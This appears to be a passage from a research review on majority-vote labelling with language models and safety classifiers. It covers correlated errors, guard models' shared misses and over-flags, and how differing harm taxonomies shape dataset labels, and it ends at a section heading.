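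| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Predicted accuracy if independent | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

The nine models agreed unanimously on 319 of the MNLI items and were correct on 290 of them (90.9%). Independent models with the same error rates would have been correct on more than 99.9% of their unanimous answers. Unanimity was still informative, since the panel was correct on only 63.1% of the items where any model disagreed.

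All nine models were wrong on 51 MNLI items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The models gave the same wrong answer on 29 of these items and split between the two wrong answers on the other 22, where their disagreement gave some warning. A safe-or-unsafe question has only one wrong answer, so the vote will be unanimous on every item that the whole panel gets wrong.

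Some of the panel's "errors" may be defensible readings. Of the 51 items that all nine models got wrong, 36 were in the third of the dataset where people disagreed most, and on average about 35% of the human annotators had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity does not explain all of the overlap, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

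Kohli tried several ways to make the votes more independent. Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the models' answers left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Using models from different companies reduced the correlation between their errors surprisingly little. On MNLI, the average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The most strongly correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Kohli's results suggest that choosing voters from different companies, as GuardZoo did, may not be enough to make their votes independent, although safety errors could follow a different pattern.

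Extra models also added little. Panels of five were worth 1.96 votes on average, and going from five models to nine added only 0.22. Removing one model improved the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases. The largest gain, 1.3 percentage points, came from dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of two other models.

Kohli then tested whether better ways of combining the votes could close the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent voters. One method estimated each model's error rates from the votes alone, and another gave more weight to models that had done well on items with known answers. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap. A third method, which also used the correlations between the models' errors, closed about 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel less accurate on AlphaNLI. Using only the best single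 model would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench, but a builder would need correct answers to identify that model.

### Shared wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. The data came from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models answering 14,042 questions and one with 349 models answering 12,032.

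When two models were both wrong on the first leaderboard, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. This measure does not carry over directly to safety labels, because two voters who are both wrong about a safe-or-unsafe question always give the same answer. But it does show that language models' mistakes have common causes beyond the difficulty of the questions, since models that were only guessing on hard questions would give matching wrong answers much less often.

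Models from the same company, or built on the same underlying model, shared more wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design. Part of this may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If a key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and appear to share an error. But if the pattern is real, replacing weak voters with stronger ones will reduce the number of errors while making the remaining errors more likely to coincide.

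Voters with different names can also be very similar. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A builder who used both would count two votes, but the second would add almost no information about errors.

Shared errors also distort the scores that one model gives another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, the key overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it counted their wrong answers as correct whenever it contained the same mistake.

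### Agreement with each other and agreement with outcomes

In most studies of voting, the correct answers are themselves human judgements. A/B tests avoid this problem by showing two versions of a web page to different visitors and measuring which one leads to more sales or sign-ups. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, had language models predict the winner from screenshots of both versions.

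Dooskin compared panels of 16 votes on about 160 tests. Two panels built on different Google models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74, and two that used the same model with different instructions agreed at 0.88. Each panel agreed with the real outcomes at only about 0.2. When both panels in a pair were unanimous, they chose the same version in all 34 tests for the different models and all 36 for the different instructions.

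Dooskin estimates that the 16 votes were worth between 1.9 and 2.6 independent ones. The estimate uses the correlation between votes rather than between errors. This method would undervalue an accurate panel, because accurate voters agree when they are right, but it matters less here because these voters were barely better than chance.

Unanimous votes were highly repeatable but much less accurate. In a check on 109 other tests, the panel was unanimous on 33. An earlier run had made predictions on 31 of those, and all 31 matched. Yet only 75.8% of the 33 unanimous predictions were right, while always choosing the new version of the page would have been right on 93.9%. The sample is too small to estimate the accuracy of unanimous predictions in general, but it shows that getting the same answer twice is poor evidence that the answer is right.

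People had the same problem. Fifteen professionals with at least two years' experience of A/B testing judged 50 tests. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.53, so their 15 votes were worth about 1.8 independent ones, but their agreement with the test outcomes was about zero. The experts and the models had probably learned the same conventional wisdom about web design, which did not predict what visitors would do.

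Dooskin's study is a company's research on its own product, and it labels these comparisons exploratory. It is also an extreme case, because a screenshot reveals little about which page will sell more, whereas the text of a chatbot conversation usually reveals much more about whether the conversation is harmful. The study is useful mainly because it shows that a panel can be consistent and confident yet nearly uninformative.

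### When a panel beats its best member

A panel is more accurate than its best member if the vote corrects that member's mistakes more often than it overrules the member's correct answers. Even independent voters do not always meet this condition. Suppose the best of three independent voters is right with probability *b*, and the other two are each right with probability *a*. The others correct the best voter with probability (1 − *b*)*a*² and wrongly overrule it with probability *b*(1 − *a*)². The panel is therefore better if

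*b* / (1 − *b*) < (*a* / (1 − *a*))².

If the weaker voters are each right 80% of the time, the right-hand side is 16, and the panel is more accurate than its best voter only if that voter's accuracy is below 16/17, or about 94%, so a voter that is right 95% of the time would do better alone. Correlated errors make it harder for the panel to outperform its best voter, because weaker voters cannot correct mistakes they share with it.

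A majority vote compares much better with the average panel member than with the best one. The nine models in Kohli's study averaged about 67.5% accuracy on the MNLI items, while their majority vote was right on 72.0%. A builder who couldn't tell which model was best would have gained about 4.5 points, on average, by using the panel instead of picking a model at random.

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest success for a large panel. Its dataset has 12,726 synthetic product descriptions in four languages, each paired with a claim about the product, such as its colour. Seven models, each with three different sets of instructions, cast 21 votes on whether each description supported its claim, contradicted it or left it open.

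The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 votes were worth about 2.6 independent ones. That is close to the figures in Kohli's study, but here the panel's accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 92.1% for the best single voter and 88.0% for the average one. A panel with two or three effective votes can evidently be more accurate than any of its members.

Using different models helped more than giving one model different instructions. Three models with one set of instructions were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three sets. A single model's errors under different instructions had a correlation of 0.53, while the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.34.

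The panel may have succeeded partly because its task usually has a clear answer, such as whether a description says that a laptop stand is silver. Many errors are therefore probably lapses that differ from model to model, which a vote can remove. Many of Kohli's items, however, had no answer that people could agree on.

Part of the panel's lead also comes from how Scarinci and colleagues set the correct answers. A system wrote each description to fit a target label. If the panel's majority matched that label, the team accepted it without human review, which happened for 88.9% of the items. An expert decided the rest. On the accepted items, the panel was therefore always scored as right, and any single voter that disagreed with it was scored as wrong.

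An expert audited 400 of the accepted items and overturned 12. After adjusting for how the team chose the sample, this implies that about 2.1% of all the reference labels are wrong in the panel's favour. Correcting them would lower the panel's accuracy from 95.2% to about 93.1%. The best single voter's accuracy could rise or fall, but it would match the panel's only if that voter had been right on roughly three-quarters of the mislabeled items. The panel's lead is therefore probably real, but smaller than three points.

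The audit also covered 100 items on which all 21 voters agreed, and the expert overturned none. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, but unanimous votes did much worse on MNLI. The evidence for these labels also included the intended label, which agreed with the panel and was partly separate because it came from the instructions for writing the description, not from reading the finished text. Safety datasets that use classifiers to label real conversations have no intended label to check against.

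Even a panel built from one model can help a little. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used a single model in three different ways to classify speakers in recordings of city council meetings. The three versions were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94.3% of the time. Voting therefore improved on the best version by one percentage point instead of nearly eight.

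De-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026), in *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, defend majority labels for research on text collections too large for people to label. Their AI-CROWD protocol takes a majority vote of 10 to 15 language models and then examines where the models disagreed. They tested it with 11 models on news topics, film reviews, encyclopedia entries and citations in scientific papers, using 1,000 items of each. They ran the citation task twice, with longer and shorter instructions.

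| Task | F1 of the majority vote | F1 of the best single model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.874 | 0.913 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Encyclopedia entries | 0.985 | 0.987 | GPT-5.1 |
| Film reviews | 0.952 | 0.961 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Citations, longer instructions | 0.791 | 0.819 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Citations, shorter instructions | 0.757 | 0.767 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

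The vote never came first on any test, but it was always close, and no single model was as dependable across all the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best model on news and citations but one of the worst on film reviews and encyclopedia entries. Averaged over the five tests, the vote had an F1 of 0.872, and the best single model, GPT-5.1, had 0.868. If the citation task is counted only once, with the longer instructions, GPT-5.1 is slightly ahead. The vote's consistency is a good argument for using it when a builder has no correct answers to help choose a model. A builder who has enough correct answers to find the best model for the task may do as well with that model alone, and will pay for one vote per item instead of 11.

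De-Marcos and colleagues say that agreement does not prove a label correct, and their results support this. The models agreed about equally on news topics and film reviews, scoring 0.90 and 0.91 on a measure similar to kappa, but the majority label was wrong on 12.6% of the news items and only 4.8% of the reviews.

The news results also show the danger of judging voters by how often they side with the majority. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate of the 11 models when measured against the human labels, but it agreed with the majority less often than nine of the other ten. A builder might have removed it from the panel as unreliable.

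## Do safety classifiers err on the same content?

Safety classifiers do share mistakes. Published figures allow estimates for two pairs, Perspective API with OpenAI Moderation on German hate speech, and two sizes of Llama Guard. By these estimates, each pair was equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent votes. No one seems to have published a count of joint errors for guard models from different companies, although many dataset builders would choose such a panel.

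### How often guard models agree

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, asked five open chatbots 346 harmful questions. They asked each question with no documents, with a Wikipedia article that contained the answer, with articles on the same topic, and with unrelated articles. Three guard models then judged the responses. The kappa between Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard was 0.66, while ShieldGemma's kappas with the other two were only 0.47 and 0.48.

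Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard flagged similar shares of the responses overall (14.1%, 16.9% and 19.6%), but the shares differed by subject. ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of responses about fraud, while the other two each flagged about 15%. It flagged 33.0% of responses about chemical weapons, twice as many as Llama Guard. Some of this disagreement comes from different policies, since none of ShieldGemma's four policies is about fraud.

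A moderate kappa is little evidence that two classifiers make different mistakes, because both may be wrong on the items where they agree. The flag rates and kappa imply that Llama Guard and ShieldGemma agreed in passing about 78% of the responses. Their kappa would be the same whether none of those responses was harmful or one in ten was.

Guard models probably do miss some of the same harmful responses. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used a language model to check whether each response gave the information that the harmful question asked for. Averaged over the chatbots and conditions, about 24% did, but a majority of the guard models flagged only 17.4% of responses. At least 7% of responses therefore gave the information without being flagged by a majority. Many of these may have been harmless, because the information came from Wikipedia. But when the researchers read such responses, they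 found some that the guard models probably should have flagged, mostly about historical events and nonviolent crimes. They don't say how many, and nobody labelled the full set for harm, so the guard models' error rates are unknown.

### Five commercial moderation services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) compared the outputs of five moderation services with existing hate-speech labels. The researchers sent about five million queries during 2024, using four datasets, three of which appear in the table. ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written statements that express hate without slurs, SBIC has real posts with implied stereotypes, and HateXplain has short posts with more explicit language.

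| Service | Hate missed in ToxiGen | Hate missed in SBIC | Benign posts flagged in HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 51.9% | 25.1% | 44.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 35.5% | 22.4% | 76.8% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 63.9% | 42.0% | 61.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 33.2% | 53.4% | 41.1% |
| Perspective API | 75.4% | 55.0% | 42.3% |

OpenAI's figure for ToxiGen looks wrong. Its reported accuracy on the same data implies that it missed about 54% of the hateful statements.

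Error rates this high guarantee some overlap. If two services miss shares *a* and *b* of the hateful items, then

*a* + *b* − 1 ≤ share missed by both ≤ the smaller of *a* and *b*,

with a minimum of zero. These limits are called Fréchet bounds, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) applies them to pairs of models that judge the same claims.

Perspective and Microsoft must therefore both have missed the same 39% or more of the hateful ToxiGen statements, and Google and Microsoft must both have flagged the same 38% or more of the benign HateXplain posts. A builder who treated agreement between either pair as ground truth would have got many wrong labels. But these minimum overlaps do not show that the errors were correlated, because independent errors would overlap more (on 48% of the hateful statements for Perspective and Microsoft).

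Two of the researchers read a sample of 928 false flags and 1,086 misses from ToxiGen and HateXplain to see what kinds of mistakes the services made. Implicit hate was the largest category of misses for every service, at 19% to 28%. Counter-speech, which challenges hate and often repeats its language, made up 6% to 9% of every service's false flags. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, made up 10% of OpenAI's false flags, 6% of Amazon's and 4% of Microsoft's, but none of Google's or Perspective's.

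The services share several weaknesses, but the researchers sampled each service's errors separately, so the audit does not show how often two services got the same sentence wrong. Some of the errors may not be errors. The researchers thought 2% to 13% of each service's false flags were in fact hateful and 7% to 12% of its misses were not.

### Sentences that two services both got wrong

*Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider, 2024), an older study of German hate speech, counts joint errors. Its dataset, GAHD, has 10,996 examples, many of which annotators wrote or selected because they fooled a German classifier. Perspective and OpenAI Moderation both misclassified 315 examples, 42% of those that at least one of them misclassified.

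If this count covers the 1,646 examples in the test set, as their other results do, it gives a rough effective number of votes:

1. At least one service was wrong on about 750 examples (315 / 0.42), so only one was wrong on about 435.
2. The average error rate was (2 × 315 + 435) / (2 × 1,646), or about 32%.
3. With independent errors at that rate, both services would have been wrong on about 172 examples, not 315.
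4. The correlation between their errors was therefore about 0.4, which makes the two services worth 2 / 1.4 ≈ 1.4 votes.

About two-thirds of the joint errors came from English examples that Goldzycher and colleagues had translated into German, and most of these were misses. Many referred to an ethnic group through altered spelling or a coded word. The team also tested five language models, with and without worked examples in the instructions. All five were wrong both times on 30 examples, all of which they had wrongly flagged. Many of these were counter-speech or reports of hate crimes.

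These examples are harder than ordinary posts, and classifiers may be especially likely to make the same mistakes on them. Two services might therefore count as more than 1.4 votes on everyday content. But GAHD is a reasonable guide for a dataset of deliberately disguised or difficult material.

### Joint errors of guard models

There is less evidence about guard models. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, note that security advice often recommends combining safeguards, but that the literature on language-model security had not measured whether any pair fails on different inputs. Their experiment included only one guard model among seven safeguards, so it cannot show how guard models' errors overlap with one another.

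The closest measurement comes from research on reducing computation. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested a small and a large version of Llama Guard 3 on the human-labelled responses in WildGuard's test set. The small model had an F1 of 0.67 and the large one 0.71. The paper also calculated that an ideal system, using the large model only when it was right and the small one was wrong, would have had an F1 of 0.81 and used the large model on 5.27% of items.

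These figures don't give the number of joint errors directly, but they narrow it down. F1 equals 2*T* / (2*T* + *E*), where *T* is the share of items that a model correctly flags and *E* is the share it gets wrong. The large model corrected 5.27% of items, and the result depends on whether these were false flags or misses:

- **All false flags.** The small model was wrong on about 9.8% of items, and both models were wrong on 4.5%.
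- **All misses.** The small model was wrong on about 14.3% of items, and both models were wrong on 9.0%.

The large model therefore repeated between 46% and 63% of the small model's errors. Across the large model's possible error rates, the error correlation is roughly 0.46 to 0.61, so the pair was worth 1.2 to 1.4 independent votes. These models are closely related, and guard models from different companies may share fewer errors.

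General language models from different companies did somewhat better in a study of chatbot responses to users with signs of psychosis. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compares Gemini, Qwen and Kimi with a human consensus. Their kappas with that consensus were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56, and their kappas with one another ranged from 0.51 to 0.70. If each model marked problems about as often as the humans did, and problems appeared in 10% to 90% of the ratings, the three models were equivalent to about 1.7 to 1.9 independent votes. Three models with the average error correlation that Kohli measured on textual inference would give almost the same result. The majority vote had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, no better than Gemini alone.

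### Weaknesses by language, culture and subject

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui et al., 2025) tested two dozen guard models, moderation services and general models in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, using labels that people had checked. Each system received a score out of 100 that combined precision and recall across all thresholds. On general prompts, every system scored lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English, by 5.7 points on average.

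The systems had more trouble with local norms than with language. One part of the benchmark contains requests for content that promotes behaviour considered wrong in a particular country. The systems scored about 36 points lower on these requests than on general prompts, even in English. They did well on prompts that mentioned local festivals or public figures but were otherwise clearly safe or harmful, so unfamiliar names were not the main problem.

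The 36-point drop probably overstates how much worse the systems became. The score tends to fall when a smaller share of the items is harmful, and this part of the benchmark has more prompts that annotators considered "sensitive", which the scoring counts as safe. Annotators also disagreed more about cultural content. Still, builders could easily overlook the sensitive items, because the three models that Tasawong and colleagues examined often rated them safe or harmful with high confidence.

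The pattern is more extreme for misinformation. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that ShieldGemma flagged 6% of English misinformation prompts and no more than 5% in seven other languages. The first version of Llama Guard had similar results. If each missed 94% of the English prompts, they must have missed at least 88% of the prompts in common. However, ShieldGemma has no policy on misinformation, so its misses reflect its taxonomy more than its ability to apply it.

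*Poly-Guard* (2025) compares 19 guard models across eight domains and finds that they have different strengths. LLM Guard, for instance, did especially well on social media. A mixed panel could benefit from these differences, but a majority vote will often overrule the model that is strongest in a given domain. In RAG-Safety-Bench, ShieldGemma flagged 33.0% of responses about chemical weapons, while the majority vote flagged 21.5%. Without human labels, it is unclear how many of the overruled flags were correct.

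### Possible causes of shared errors

Reliance on keywords is the best-established cause of shared errors. In the audit of commercial services, Hartmann and colleagues replaced the names of majority groups with those of minority groups in otherwise identical sentences. All five services gave higher hate scores, on average, to sentences with LGBTQIA+ terms. The word "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is direct evidence that the word itself affected the score.

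Guard models also respond to keywords, but to very different degrees. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), IBM's Granite guard model flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts containing one word typical of attacks on chatbots and 10.6% of those containing three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5%, while ShieldGemma flagged none. Zaratiana and colleagues found that their own model flagged some harmless prompts that used phrases such as "burn it down" figuratively.

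Classifiers that share training data could learn to make the same errors. An experiment by Goldzycher and colleagues with GAHD shows how strongly training data can affect one model. A German classifier trained on existing datasets correctly classified only 36% of neutral statements that mentioned protected groups. Adding 800 examples from a mostly hateful part of GAHD lowered this to 4%, while instead adding 800 from a mostly non-hateful part raised it to 94%.

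Shared training sets among guard models are also well documented. GLiGuard was trained on WildGuard's training data, and so was LR-Guard, the model in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026). But it is only an inference that this makes them fail on the same items. A model trained on this data can apparently avoid relying heavily on keywords, since LR-Guard flagged only 4% of the harmless prompts in a test built around alarming language.

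Training on labels from the same large model is another plausible cause of shared errors, but no study has tested it directly. GPT-4 supplied most of WildGuard's training labels, so classifiers trained on those labels may repeat GPT-4's mistakes. To test this, researchers would need to train similar classifiers on labels from different sources, then use human labels to identify and compare their errors. The human labels would also have to be reliable. Zaratiana and colleagues concluded that doubtful benchmark labels caused a substantial share of their model's apparent errors.

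The evidence on whether models with a common base make the same errors is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that general language models built on the same base share more wrong answers. For safety classifiers, *ThinkGuard* (2025) describes Aegis Guard, which Nvidia built on Llama Guard, as behaving much like Llama Guard, but supports this with examples rather than a count of joint errors.

Further training can also make a guard model behave very differently from its base. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* compares Llama Guard 4 with Llama 4 Scout, the general model it treats as the base, giving both Bluesky's policy. Among posts that Bluesky had already moderated, Llama Guard missed 39% of the harmful ones and Llama 4 Scout missed 4%, so Scout can have missed at most about a tenth of the harmful posts that Llama Guard missed. Llama Guard also flagged 4.5% of a set of safe posts,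 compared with 2.0% for Llama 4 Scout. A common base therefore does not guarantee common errors, although it may still make them more likely.

Translated English training data is the least tested explanation. Tasawong and colleagues argue that most multilingual guard models learn from machine translations, which leave out culturally specific harms. In their experiment, telling a model trained on large amounts of Southeast Asian text to consider local norms raised its score by 7.3 points on prompts in the region's languages. The same instruction slightly lowered the scores of Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o. This suggests that regional knowledge helps, but the models also differed in other ways. A direct test would be to train the same guard model once on translated examples and once on examples written by native speakers, then compare the errors.

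## Whose definition of harm do the labels carry?

Because safety classifiers follow different policies, a builder who combines their votes also chooses between definitions of harm, often without meaning to.

### Therapy conversations

*AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three safety classifiers on 258 transcripts of counselling sessions. Llama Guard 3 flagged 28% of annotations, OpenAI Moderation 2% and ShieldGemma 1%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags fell under "Specialized Advice", its category for financial, medical or legal advice. Counsellors give guidance all the time, and neither of the other classifiers has a category for it. Without that category, Llama Guard would have flagged about 3%, or slightly more if some transcripts flagged for advice also fell under other categories.

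The study does not report how often the three classifiers flagged the same material, so each voting rule gives a range.

| Rule | Marked unsafe | Marked unsafe without "Specialized Advice" |
|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 28–31% | 3–6% |
| Majority (two of three) | 0–3% | 0–3% |
| All must agree to flag | 0–1% | 0–1% |
| Unanimity filter | 0–1%, with 27–31% dropped | 0–1%, with 2–6% dropped |

The any-flag rule marks either about 30% or about 5% of the same transcripts unsafe, depending on one entry in Meta's category list. If the classifiers apply their own lists correctly, an any-flag rule enforces every category on any of the three lists, a majority rule enforces those on at least two, and an all-must-agree rule enforces only those on all three. A unanimity filter, which keeps only the transcripts on which all the classifiers agree, removes the counsellors' advice from the dataset, so a model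 trained on the rest would see few examples of it.

A bank might want Llama Guard's rule against medical advice, but a counselling service could hardly operate under it.

The flags also matched human judgments of harm poorly. Llama Guard caught 34% of the counsellors' responses that people had labelled harmful. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful responses flagged and the share of benign ones passed, was 0.51, so it also flagged about 33% of the benign ones. (Both rates are above 28%, so this comparison must have used a different set of items.) OpenAI Moderation caught 9% of the harmful responses and ShieldGemma 3%.

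Even the human annotators took their definition of harm from a company. They used OpenAI's categories, which do not include bad advice as such. They reached a kappa of 0.64 on the first 25 transcripts, then discussed the criteria and divided up the rest.

Kim and colleagues also tried giving each classifier another's categories and rules, but got no reliable results. OpenAI Moderation, for instance, can only return its own fixed labels. A builder who uses ready-made classifiers may therefore be unable to make them all follow one policy.

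### One model under two policies

Differences between classifiers reflect both policy and ability. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label lets users change the policy without changing the model, because controversial content counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores, out of 100, for both modes on seven sets of English prompts. The table compares the version with 8 billion parameters to PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, which has the highest average score of the other models.

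| Test set | Qwen3Guard, strict | Qwen3Guard, loose | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI's moderation test set | 68.8 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 90.3 |
| Aegis2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| WildGuard's test set | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.0 |

Switching Qwen3Guard from strict to loose mode raises its score on ToxicChat by 13.9 points and lowers it on Aegis by 15.4. Model size matters much less. The smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores four to five points below the 8-billion version on ToxicChat in the same mode, and within a point of it on Aegis.

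The scores also show roughly how each dataset treats controversial prompts. F1 equals 2*T* / (*F* + *P*), where *T* is the number of correct flags, *F* the number of all flags and *P* the number of harmful items. If a classifier flags *n* more items, and a share *q* of them are harmful, its new score is

(2*T* + 2*qn*) / (*F* + *P* + *n*),

which always lies between the old score and 2*q*. On ToxicChat, flagging the controversial prompts lowered F1 from 0.828 to 0.689, so 2*q* must be below 0.689. Fewer than 35% of those prompts therefore had a "toxic" label. On Aegis, flagging them raised F1 from 0.760 to 0.914, so more than 45% had an "unsafe" label. The prompts differ between the datasets, and those in Aegis may really be worse, but a difference in labelling policy is at least as likely an explanation.

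Qwen's report gives the 8-billion-parameter model an average of 90.0, which is higher than either average in the table. According to a note under the results, this figure uses the better mode for each test set. That is a reasonable way to measure how well the model can fit a known policy, but it makes the comparison with PolyGuard unfair, because PolyGuard has only one setting. A company that deploys Qwen3Guard also has to choose a mode without seeing the correct answers. With either mode fixed, PolyGuard has the higher average.

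A builder who uses Qwen3Guard as a voter has to make the same choice, unless the dataset keeps "controversial" as a separate vote, as SafeAtlas-VL does. The choice affects only borderline cases within Qwen's categories, so neither mode helps with a harm that those categories leave out.

### Harms missing from every list

Suppose a child asks a chatbot for help with homework about volcanoes and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend got angry the night before. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, looked for a safety category that would cover such a message. They examined 174 categories from 17 taxonomies, benchmarks and usage policies, and sorted them by what each definition describes:

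- 104 describe what the model says;
- 25 describe what the user intends;
- 15 describe the user's own condition;
- 30 are too vague to sort.

Of the 15 categories about the user's condition, ten concern harm that the AI system causes, such as emotional dependency. One concerns self-harm, two concern children revealing personal information, and two don't specify the source of the harm. None covers harm that another person is doing to the child.

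Child abuse appears on many of the lists, but as something a model must not encourage or a user must not request. Llama Guard's category for violent crimes, for example, covers responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" them. The child-safety benchmark KORA has a category called "Domestic Harm, Neglect & Home Instability", but its definition covers only what a chatbot must not say.

A panel of Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Perspective API would therefore have no category for the child's message and would probably pass it unanimously. This differs from the blind spots discussed earlier, where classifiers miss content that their own policies forbid. Here every classifier would have applied its policy correctly, so more accurate classifiers would not help, and testing each one against its own policy would not reveal a problem.

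Egal and Taskin sent five invented disclosures to six chatbots, but they did not run classifiers on such messages. None of the 30 replies asked the kind of open, non-leading question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. All six chatbots recognised the harm when a child reported the abuse of a friend and asked how to keep it secret, but they did much worse when children mentioned their own situation in passing. This small test can't show that the missing category caused the poor replies, because a chatbot's reply depends on much more than moderation categories. The evidence about the category lists is stronger, although the 30 vague categories include all 13 of WildGuard's.

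For a content filter, "safe" may still be the right label for the child's message. Most systems respond to a flag by blocking the message or refusing to answer, which could make things worse for the child. An automatic alert to a parent could do the same if the parent is the abuser. And because children often say things like "my dad yelled at me", a sensitive detector would raise many false alarms. The "safe" label becomes misleading if someone later uses the dataset to train or test a system meant to notice children in danger.

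### How categories pass from one taxonomy to the next

Builders often borrow categories from earlier systems, so several taxonomies can have the same omissions. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) took its default taxonomy from the S-Eval benchmark to avoid the biases and inconsistencies that a new one could introduce. *ConsisGuard* (2026) also follows S-Eval and states that its policy may be incomplete.

Another widely used source is MLCommons, an industry consortium whose AILuminate standard lists 12 hazards. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard first used six categories written by Meta and later switched to 13 hazards from MLCommons. Wang and colleagues based SafeAtlas-VL's taxonomy on that of an earlier dataset, SPA-VL. The SPA-VL taxonomy combined the category lists of the first two Llama Guards with usage policies from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic, among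 other sources. SafeAtlas-VL also used Llama Guard 4 as one of its voters.

An established list of harms has had more scrutiny than one written for a single project, and classifier developers who borrow it can compare results. But when two classifiers are based on the same list, their agreement is no evidence that the list is right.

Including two classifiers with the same policy can change the outcome of a vote. Egal and Taskin found that Llama Guard 3 and 4 have identical category lists, including "Specialized Advice". If Llama Guard 4 had replaced ShieldGemma in Kim and colleagues' panel and flagged the same material as Llama Guard 3, a majority rule would have marked 28% of the material unsafe, instead of 3% at most. The second Llama Guard would have added another vote based on Meta's policy on advice, but no new information about the conversations.

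### What merging leaves out

Anyone who combines datasets has to fit their labels into one list. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found at least ten non-equivalent labelling schemes, ranging from a plain offensive-or-not label to a hierarchy of 12 hazards. It maps them to six categories and calls the mapping "a documented judgment, not a measurement". It also keeps every original label so that readers who disagree can redo the mapping. Many dataset creators could do the same with little effort.

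Merging different classifiers' categories can leave some out. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LIONGUARD 2*, built a classifier for the Singapore government with six categories of harm. To compare it with other systems, they mapped each system's categories to these six and did not count flags that fitted none of them. This excluded Llama Guard's categories for specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property and elections. The mapping is fair to Llama Guard, which would otherwise be penalised for flagging things that the Singapore policy does not cover. But on the therapy transcripts, the same mapping would have removed about nine-tenths of Llama Guard's flags.

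Other categories have the same name but different meanings. Tan and colleagues' policy defines hate by traits that Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines protect, such as race, religion and disability. Sexuality is not among them, so the policy counts a slur against gay people as an insult. Llama Guard's hate category covers contempt based on "sensitive, personal characteristics", which would normally include sexuality. The mapping still treats the two hate categories as equivalent. If Llama Guard flags such a slur as hate, its "unsafe" verdict is right under both policies, but its category is wrong under Tan and colleagues' policy.

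Content that fits no specific category may end up in a residual one. *SalamahBench* (2026), a test of Arabic language models, maps several datasets to MLCommons hazards and places false or misleading information under "Others", so it gives no separate score for misinformation.

How finely a taxonomy divides harms also matters. *BELLS-O* (2026) criticises taxonomies that give cyber attacks several entries but combine assault, drug offences and harassment in one. If a benchmark averages its scores by category, a list with three entries for cyber attacks and one for everything else gives cyber attacks three-quarters of the weight. GuardZoo's rule requires voters to agree on the categories as well as on "unsafe". Under such a rule, a more finely divided list gives voters more ways to disagree, so it affects which items receive consensus labels.

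### Labels that change under another policy

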